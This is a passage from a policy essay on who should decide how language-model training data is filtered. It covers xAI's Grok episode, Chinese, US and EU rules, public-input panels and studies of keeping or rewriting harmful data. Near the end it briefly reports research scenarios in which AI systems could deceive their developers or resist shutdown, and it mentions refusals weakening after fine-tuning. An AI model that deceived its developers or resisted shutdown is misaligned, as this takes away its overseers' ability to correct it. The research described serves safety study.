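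Customers' freedom to leave, which a defender might cite, only helps with failures that customers notice. Someone who gets a rude answer can switch to another chatbot, but nobody notices that an answer is missing because the developer deleted 30,000 examples. The claim that developers answer for their products is also weaker than it seems. Mozilla finds it unclear who is to blame for a chatbot's racist remarks when one company pretrained the model and another fine-tuned it.

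The best-known example for critics of private power comes from Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. In June 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, told a user of Musk's social network X that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was objectively false, that Grok was parroting the legacy media, and that he was working on it. On June 21 he announced that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for training.

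This is roughly the filtering loop with one man as the judge. He saw an output he disliked and proposed to fix it by changing the training data. The change xAI is known to have made in the following weeks was instead to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. In early July it added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line. On July 12 it apologized, blaming an update that had brought back old instructions and saying the underlying language model was not at fault.

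xAI released Grok 4 in the same week, but Musk was soon complaining that hours of work on the system prompt had not been enough, because there was too much "garbage" in the foundation model. The next one, he promised, would learn from more selective data. So in mid-July the curation was still a plan. The episode is good evidence that an owner can set out to retrain a model around his own view of what is true, and that nobody outside the company has to agree. It is not evidence that he did it.

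Whether a company changes a model's behavior through its system prompt or its training data also affects how much outsiders can see. Outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's system prompt because xAI had been publishing the prompts since May. If the company had instead deleted a few thousand news articles from the training data, outsiders would have had no such text to read.

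### What a government could add

A legislature can claim a mandate that no company has. It can bind every firm, including unwilling ones, and people who dislike its choices can vote it out or take it to court. China, the United States and the European Union have each made rules that affect what models learn or produce. Only the European rules include a statute passed by an elected parliament, so the Chinese and American rules are examples of control by the executive instead.

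### China's standard

China has gone furthest, with a national standard for generative AI services offered to the public that has been in force since November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 safety risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harming the national image, and promoting violence or pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, including by gender, age, belief and region. The rest cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights such as privacy and reputation, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical services.

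Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, a provider has to check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the first 29 risks, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider checks the data again after collection, then filters everything it keeps, using keywords, classifiers or people. An assessor who inspects at least 4,000 items by hand should find 96% of them acceptable.

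The 5% limit implies a value judgment of the kind Rudner described. Under the rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake, dropping a whole source at 5% makes sense only if keeping a harmful document is at least 19 times as bad as losing a harmless one. The implied ratio is even higher because providers must also filter the sources they keep, which would catch many of the harmful documents anyway.

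All of this is content filtering. But the standard also tells providers to measure what the model does. The suggested test materials are unusually specific:

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | Monthly |
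| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | Monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each listed subject, including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs | Monthly |

The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of all 31 risks. It suggests using the test questions to improve the model and then testing again, which is close to a behavior-driven loop. A provider who wanted to add attribution would already have test prompts, a list of harms and a pass mark. The provider could also base the proportions of target outputs on the standard's minimum question counts, with 400 on core values and 100 on commercial violations.

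The standard in the last row of the table deserves some credit for limiting refusals. A cautious company might have its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics, but under the standard the model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content. However, providers also have to bring outputs closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", even though a view can be out of the mainstream without being wrong.

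The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, but companies have reason to comply because it supports the filing and registration of AI services. Its translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, doubt how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Many of those companies helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so even here the roles of developer and state are not clearly separate.

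### Federal action in the United States

The US government has focused on ideological bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, is that models should be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs unless the user has prompted them or can readily see them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memo on how to apply the order, quotes both principles.

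The two principles govern outputs and intentions, and neither specifies what a developer should delete. A developer could break the second by filtering training data just as easily as by writing instructions. The memo lets agencies ask what a vendor did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, and which outputs the vendor's safety filters restrict, though it advises them not to demand a model's weights. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter putting the memo into practice.

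The wording has since softened. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause and twice asked for comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, some of them to the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government keeps the right to test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report within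 seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails, which could include retraining on newly filtered data.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, fifteen months after the order. It is a deviation from GSA's existing rules, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The fifteen-month gap supports the developers' claim to be quicker.

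These rules bind only companies that sell to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed going further in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In the agency's view, a company that distorts its model's outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological objective could be deceiving its customers. In the FTC's announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The proposal also targets state laws, such as Colorado's, that the agency says push companies to alter outputs. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026.

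### What European law covers

The European Union has no general list of text that a developer must keep out of training data. A developer may train on insults, propaganda or bad medical advice without breaking the EU's AI Act. Other laws still apply. For example, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime whether or not someone means to train on them.

The Act instead sets duties according to how a system is used. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to examine training data for biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures to prevent and reduce those biases. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like hiring tools.

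Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document how they selected and filtered their data and publish a summary of it. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks. To help them comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. One safety measure it gives as an example is filtering training data, including data that might give a model undesirable tendencies. This is the closest European rules come to addressing filtering by model behavior. Developers identify the undesirable tendencies themselves, but the code requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

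### State control of opinion

Critics of government control worry that a state with the power to define harm will treat disagreement as harmful. China's list is an easy example. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard on training data, carries a note that safety there includes censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. Voters can't remove the people who wrote that definition, so the argument that lawmakers should decide because they are elected doesn't apply to them.

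In the United States, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) raised the same worry about the FTC's proposal. These advocacy groups argue that it would make the agency an arbiter of truth, and that a future commission could use the same authority against what a model says about climate science or vaccine safety. They also object that a regulator can't order developers to return to an unaltered model, because no such model exists. Every stage of development involves choices, starting with the selection of training data. They are right about this, and the point applies to filtering in particular, since leaving the data unfiltered is also a choice that has effects.

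Their legal argument would restrict lawmakers a great deal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to show. The groups reason that developers' choices in building a model deserve the same protection. If so, deciding which examples to delete is editing, and a federal law that set the target outputs would have to survive First Amendment scrutiny. But the court was ruling on feeds of other people's posts, and its reasoning applies less directly to training sets, which are processed by machines rather than read by people. The ACLU (2026), commenting on the same proposal, takes the more cautious position that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not. Even the three groups accept that the government may well be entitled to set terms for the models it buys.

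Defenders of public authority can point to the GSA clause in reply, because the agency removed much of the language that companies and others had complained about. People outside xAI had no comparable procedure for contesting Musk's plan. But the successful commenters on the clause were mostly people who sell AI to the government, and the agency kept its power to test for anything it chooses.

Pan and colleagues' biased biographies, which made a model better at recognizing male physicians than female ones, show how far apart these authorities are. A Chinese provider would have to treat gender discrimination in the data as unhealthy content. A European company building a hiring tool would, once Article 10 applies, have to look for the bias and correct it. An American company would be free to delete the examples, but the FTC, in its proposal as the three groups quote it, warns against a developer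 who might "suppress accuracy" for the sake of "so-called 'equity'". The company would have a good answer here, because removing the bias makes the model more accurate about women. It would be harder to defend training a model not to assume that a nurse is a woman, since that assumption is usually correct. Chinese and European officials might think this training prevents discrimination, while American officials might think it suppresses a fact.

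All three governments, however, leave the choice of target outputs to companies. Chinese providers write their own 2,000 questions and procedures for recognizing a violation. European developers assess their own models' tendencies, and American contractors decide what reasonable efforts at objectivity require. To control what a behavior-driven filter removes, a government would have to inspect those questions and judgments, and it would need staff who could tell when a company had chosen easy questions.

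## The case for letting the public and affected groups decide

Companies and governments that define harm do so for many people who disagree about what is harmful. One reader may find the crude stories about television characters in Goodfire's data harmless while another finds them degrading, and they may still disagree after hearing each other's full arguments. Philosophers call this reasonable disagreement, because it can arise without anyone being ignorant or dishonest. People weigh dignity, safety and free expression differently, and their experiences have led them to worry about different things.

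A behavior-driven filter settles such a dispute for everyone who uses the model, so the losing side can fairly ask why the winning definition should bind them. The developer can't answer that the definition is correct, because that is what they dispute. They might still accept the result of a procedure that gave their view the same chance as any other, as voters accept an election their candidate lost. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites a version of this argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who sees the task as finding principles that "are widely held to be fair". One way to find them, he argues, is a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage.

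Some procedures are fairer than others, even though people disagree about procedures too and someone has to choose one. Organizers of public input make many such choices alone. But if a company picks the target outputs in private, the losing side has no chance to influence the decision. The argument also applies only to disagreements that remain when people are informed and acting in good faith, so it doesn't support a public vote on whether images of child sexual abuse belong in a training set.

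### What people exposed to a harm know

Another argument for consulting people is that they know things the developer doesn't. A blind user asks how to fry an egg, and the model suggests touching the hot pan. Someone with agoraphobia asks for everything that could go wrong outside and gets a thorough list, which makes their fear worse. A toxicity classifier would probably pass both answers because neither is rude.

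These examples come from *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people. The team, all at Microsoft, held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and then developed 12 categories of harm. Disabled contributors could in effect veto any category they didn't recognize as meaningful. One category is pity, which has no counterpart among the MLCommons hazards. The team gave three models 175 prompts, and two annotators with experience of disability labeled each of the 525 answers.

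Overt toxicity was rare. Stereotyping was the most common problem, making up 42% of the answers that both annotators called harmful. Ordinary questions that weren't meant to provoke the model got a harmful answer 13.9% of the time. A developer who tests only for slurs and illegal instructions would miss most of these harmful answers.

Even with their experience, the two annotators disagreed about 143 answers, or 27.2%, and on pity they agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Annotators gave their highest harm ratings to prompts in categories close to their own disabilities. A fifth rater, chosen for expertise in red teaming (attacking a system to find its failures), resolved the disputes, so more than a quarter of the final labels depended on one person's judgment. This rater called 57 of the disputed answers harmful, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%.

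The arguments from fairness and from knowledge can also support different panels, since fairness suggests an equal say for everyone and knowledge suggests more for the people at risk. A random sample of 1,000 adults would contain only a handful of blind people, who could lose a vote about hot pans to people who had never thought about the problem.

### How raters disagree

If raters disagreed only because some were careless, clearer instructions would solve the problem and there would be little to vote on. To test this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After dropping 19 raters for poor-quality work, they had 104 ratings of every conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

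In-house safety experts also rated the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. Letting this crowd decide would therefore have loosened the standard. However, "unsafe" was a broad label, since a rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, including some about matters such as endorsing brands and celebrities.

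Levels of agreement differed between racial groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

A larger study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images from 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. It estimated how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. All three differences were statistically significant but small. Narrower groups could be more cohesive. For example, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed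 with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

Agreement across all the raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately favored images on which earlier raters disagreed, so the figure applies to hard cases, not images in general.

The same 637 people could explain their ratings, and they left 5,372 comments. Wang, Díaz and colleagues read these for concerns that the official categories of bias, violence and sexual content had missed, and presented the results in *Just a Strange Pic* at a 2025 conference on AI ethics. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, often about images they didn't call harmful. Some treated a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. Others judged the prompt as well as the image, so they counted a racist prompt against a harmless image. A third of the raters left no comments, and 90 people left more than 20 each,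 so the comments overrepresent people who like to explain themselves.

Raters also scored each image from 0 to 4 for harm to themselves and for harm to others. White raters averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Women gave higher scores than men, and removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images barely changed the gap, so those images don't seem to explain it.

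Wang and colleagues also found that comments about purity, a moral concern linked to disgust, were associated with higher harm ratings and more disagreement. This would suggest some raters count as harm what Feinberg would have called offense. The evidence is weak because the team used GPT-4o to detect moral concerns, and in a check against human labels, GPT-4o identified only 20% of the texts about purity.

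People from the same culture can disagree just as sharply. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examines the 50 answers on which native Arabic annotators differed most about cultural appropriateness. Each received both the lowest and the highest possible rating. One prompt asked for a story about a woman who splits her inheritance equally with her infant brother. Two annotators gave the answer the lowest rating and one gave it the highest, which the paper links to the answer being fiction. Ratings of another answer, about a daughter living with her boyfriend, differed only because an annotator made a mistake. A panel with one Arab member would have recorded one of these opinions, or the mistake, as the Arab view.

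### Choosing the jurors

A toxicity classifier normally learns from the majority label, so it reflects the views of whoever happened to annotate the data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that requires its owner to choose whose views count. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would score a comment from 0 to 4. The owner then fills 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the moderator of a forum for parents gives eight seats to parents.

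The program draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's score. It takes the average for each jury and then the median of those averages. A result of 1, which means "slightly toxic", or higher counts as toxic. For a single jury, the average is

$$v = \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k s_k$$

where $p_k$ is the number of seats held by group $k$ and $s_k$ is the group's predicted score. Suppose jurors from group X would give a comment 0.6 and jurors from group Y would give it 1.6. With seven seats for X and five for Y, the average is 1.02 and the comment is toxic. Moving one seat from Y to X lowers it to 0.93, and the comment passes. The system can search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, which shows the owner how much depends on the choice of jury.

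Gordon and colleagues tried the system with 18 moderators of online communities, 16 of whom produced juries suitable for analysis. The annotators in the original data were on average 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members, and on average they reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts. The comments whose verdicts changed were more divisive. Two random annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

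The 13.6% reflects a change of model as well as the choice of different jurors. In predicting the average score of ordinary groups of annotators, with no jurors selected, the jury model had a typical error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some verdicts therefore probably changed only because the jury model predicts annotators' scores more accurately.

The experiment also shows that knowing annotators' groups does little to improve predictions of their individual scores. The standard classifier's predictions were off by 0.90 on average. Adding the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual histories reduced it to 0.61. This is consistent with the small group differences that Rastogi and colleagues found.

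The members of such a jury never meet, hear one another's reasons, or see the comment, because the program only predicts their reactions. The owner also picks the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues warn that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. A developer who used the method to choose target outputs would still make the central decision, although outsiders could at least inspect a published list of seats.

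### Two trials of public input

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further by asking people directly. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a list of written principles, the constitution, and then learns from the preferred ones. These principles serve much the same purpose as a judge prompt. Huang and colleagues had 1,002 American adults propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that the method couldn't fulfill, leaving 275 statements.

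The team sorted the voters into two opinion groups by how they voted, and scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This multiplies together the shares of each group $g$ likely to agree. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.38, below the cutoff of about 0.72. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each to pass. The researchers chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

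The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The team trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test, and the two models scored nearly the same in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. Human raters found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness. The team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

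The trial didn't involve data filtering. Both models had the same pretraining data, the same human feedback and the same prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, though Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic later added respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. This addition resembles one of the public's principles.

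OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec. When it released the February 2025 version, it was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published that August, describes an exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained each ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

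People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The figure may overstate how much people agree with the Spec, because OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

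Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI staff decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI didn't ask the participants to check the final proposals.

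*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with scoring guides drawn from the values people gave for their preferences. Of OpenAI's work, this is the closest to a public judge prompt. But the changes OpenAI described in 2025 were to the Spec, not to the selection of training data, and staff across the company still have final approval of the Spec.

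### Where a panel could enter the loop

The same techniques could give people a say over the filter itself. Disabled people in workshops like those of Kim and colleagues could write the test prompts. A panel could read a sample of the model's answers and choose which become target outputs. People could vote on statements for the judge prompt, such as "Count an answer as harmful if it ignores a disability the user has mentioned and so puts them in danger." They could also set the threshold by saying how many harmless documents they would give up to remove one harmful one.

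Target outputs are probably the best place to begin, because people find examples easier to judge than rules. When Huang and colleagues tried their voting system without sample statements, participants were often confused and made proposals outside its scope. OpenAI showed people answers instead of asking them to read the Spec. Choosing a threshold is harder because people must weigh one loss against another, which OpenAI's participants never had to do.

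Someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose three panels read the same eight documents and flag the ones they consider harmful.

| Document | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C | Number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | | | 1 |
| 2 | Flag | | | 1 |
| 3 | Flag | Flag | | 2 |
| 4 | Flag | Flag | Flag | 3 |
| 5 | | Flag | Flag | 2 |
| 6 | | Flag | Flag | 2 |
| 7 | | | Flag | 1 |
| 8 | | | Flag | 1 |

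If the developer removes every document that any panel flags, it removes all eight. Majority rule removes four, documents 3 to 6, and requiring unanimity removes only document 4. All three rules treat the panels equally, but the first removes eight times as many documents as the last.

In this example, majority rule would remove exactly the documents panel B flagged. It would keep documents 1 and 2, which panel A wanted removed, and documents 7 and 8, which panel C wanted removed. That is a bad result if documents 7 and 8 endanger the people in C in a way the others don't notice. The developer could instead remove everything flagged by either a majority or C, which would delete documents 3 to 8. The argument from knowledge supports such a rule, but only for harms that C is better able to recognize. If C merely dislikes documents 7 and 8, it has no special claim to have them removed, and other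 people may have good reasons to keep them.

If the eight items are target outputs instead of training documents, the choice of rule matters more. Under unanimity, attribution would search the whole training set for examples resembling a single output, and anything odd about that output would affect the entire ranking. A developer could publish the list each rule produces before choosing a rule, so that the panels could see which items they would lose.

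### Representation, majorities, cost and dangerous knowledge

A thousand people can't represent everyone who uses a model. Huang and colleagues excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI and couldn't balance their sample by race, because the survey company didn't track it. OpenAI required participants to read English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger dataset from Meta, with 15,000 participants in five countries, but a larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out relevant groups. When OpenAI earlier funded experiments in public input, it found that the digital divide could skew results, and many of the teams saw public opinion change from day to day.

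Letting a company's staff decide also has a sampling problem. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, all of them inside one company. Even a flawed sample of the public is broader than that. The bigger danger is that a company will use a thin sample to avoid blame for its own decisions. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries this way, and they insist that the organization remains responsible. Changing opinions are a reason to ask the public again before each major retraining, and to act mainly on views that hold steady.

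Public input can also give power to majorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the Anthropic trial as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. This is a little unfair to group-aware consensus, which gives a low score to any statement that one of the opinion groups rejects. But group-aware consensus protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. Suppose 4% of participants have a disability, are spread evenly over two opinion groups and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.92, and passes easily. A separate panel of disabled people would protect them better if it had power over a defined set of harms, similar to the veto in *DisaBench*.

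Public input on harmful outputs can be affordable. Rastogi and colleagues paid each participant $22.50 to rate about 50 images, or 45 cents per rating. At that rate, 25 people could each judge 1,000 candidate outputs for about $11,000, while having 25 people judge every one of the 260,000 pairs in the Dolci dataset would cost almost $3 million. Behavior-driven filters are therefore unusually well suited to public input, because people need to judge only the outputs, and attribution then finds the related training data. Long answers take more time to judge than images, and these estimates leave out recruitment and staff, but even several times $11,000 is little for a company that trains large models. Relying on so few outputs also makes errors more serious, since a few poorly chosen ones can lead to thousands of deletions.

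Some material shouldn't be shown to a panel. Most people can't tell whether a laboratory protocol would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and showing them the protocols that would is itself a risk. In these cases, the public could choose the goal and let specialists judge the outputs. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) similarly proposes combining public will with expert intelligence. Few people dispute that a model shouldn't help build biological weapons, so the argument from disagreement adds little there. But they may well disagree about how much ordinary biology a developer should delete to prevent that help. A panel could answer that question by looking at the harmless textbooks and papers that the specialists' filter would remove, without seeing a dangerous protocol.

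## The case for keeping the data and deciding later

Some researchers think that very little training data should be deleted, whether a company, a legislature or a panel controls the filter. A deletion made before pretraining affects everyone who later uses the model, including people whose needs nobody foresaw, such as a historian of lynching or a moderator who wants help spotting racist slang. Undoing it means training the model again. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and can write a different one for each product. If developers can shape behavior after pretraining, people who disagree about harm don't have to settle the matter in advance for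 everyone.

The other argument for keeping the data is that a model may need to have seen harmful material to recognize it. This is a claim about how models learn, so researchers can test it.

### Training on 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

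They expected the abuse to help because of how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so concepts have to share. If $v_i$ is the direction of length 1 that stands for concept $i$ in the model's activations, the concept's entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

which is its overlap with its closest neighbor. When a concept is rare in the training data, its direction may lie close to that of something unrelated, and pushing the model away from one will damage the other. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of rare features fell as the team added data for them. The billion-parameter model showed something similar. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the version with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

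Keeping the toxic data should help when someone later tries to make the model less toxic. Li and colleagues tried several methods of doing this, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. They measured toxicity from 0 to 100 with Perspective, an automated scorer, and used the loss on ordinary web text to check how much each method reduced general ability. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10% 4chan text.

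| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 2.6 in the last row is less impressive because strong steering also badly damaged that model's ability to process ordinary text. In a better comparison, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering and lost much less ability. The benefit from steering shrank above 10% 4chan text. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning benefited little from the 4chan text at any level.

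This is decent evidence that exposure to toxic data makes toxicity easier to control, at least in a very small model and by Perspective's definition of toxicity. But without treatment, the 4chan model was the more toxic of the two, so keeping the data is a good policy only if someone reliably treats the model later.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful text but present it differently. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had classifiers score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, explaining the risks and adding context. The model turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

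The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them standard safety training. It then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals. Afterward, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained only on pages that scored 0 complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. A further technique, which tags harmful passages during training and steers the model away from the tag, lowered it to 8.4%.

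Maini and colleagues conclude that "Safety is not about censorship." Deletion alone did fail in their experiments, but rewriting accounts for only about five points of the improvement over raw text. Most of the rest came from new material on what a model should refuse and why. Somebody has to write that material, and the categories of request the assistant refuses include sexual content, which people disagree about.

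Rewriting also involves judgment. One of the paper's examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture, and the parent explains that some people "did very hurtful things to others" because of racism. The lines the paper prints leave out the city, the year and the souvenir trade. A teacher of small children might prefer this version, but a historian would object that those facts had been deleted.

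Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, would keep web pages that discuss a harm without promoting it. They call these pages topical, pages that promote a harm toxic, and the rest safe. A guide to recovering from an eating disorder is topical, while a forum that encourages anorexia is toxic. GPT-4o sorted three million pages for the team and labeled 3.9% of FineWeb, a popular training set, as toxic and 10.6% as topical. A filter that dropped every page about these harms would lose almost three useful pages for each toxic one.

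The distinction is good, but it depends on the writer's intent, which is hard to judge from a page. GPT-4o found only 61% of the pages that two in-house experts had labeled as promoting hate or violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the errors to news reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them, the kind of page the distinction is meant to protect. Where the line falls can also seem odd. A test passage saying that only manufacturers used to study microwave ovens, and that they had an interest in a positive story, counts as topical. A model's continuation, that the manufacturers don't want to examine the ovens' effects on food and health, counts as toxic. Mendu and colleagues worked only in English, acknowledge that their categories ignore cultural differences, and haven't yet trained a model on data filtered this way.

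### Adding good examples, and when to add them

Tice and colleagues compared adding data with removing it. They built 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI system can, for example, deceive its developers or accept being shut down, and recorded how often a model chose the bad option. A model trained on ordinary web text chose it 45% of the time on the main set of scenarios. Deleting most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, lowered this to 31%. Keeping everything and adding stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. The team had written the added documents around those same scenarios, but on scenarios it had held back, adding documents still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while deletion lowered it to 22%.

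These are multiple-choice answers, which may not predict what a model would do with real power. Performance on general tests also fell by two to four points. Even so, adding a small amount of data had a much larger effect than removing a large amount. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Models can combine harmless material into unsafe behavior, so the paper proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text.

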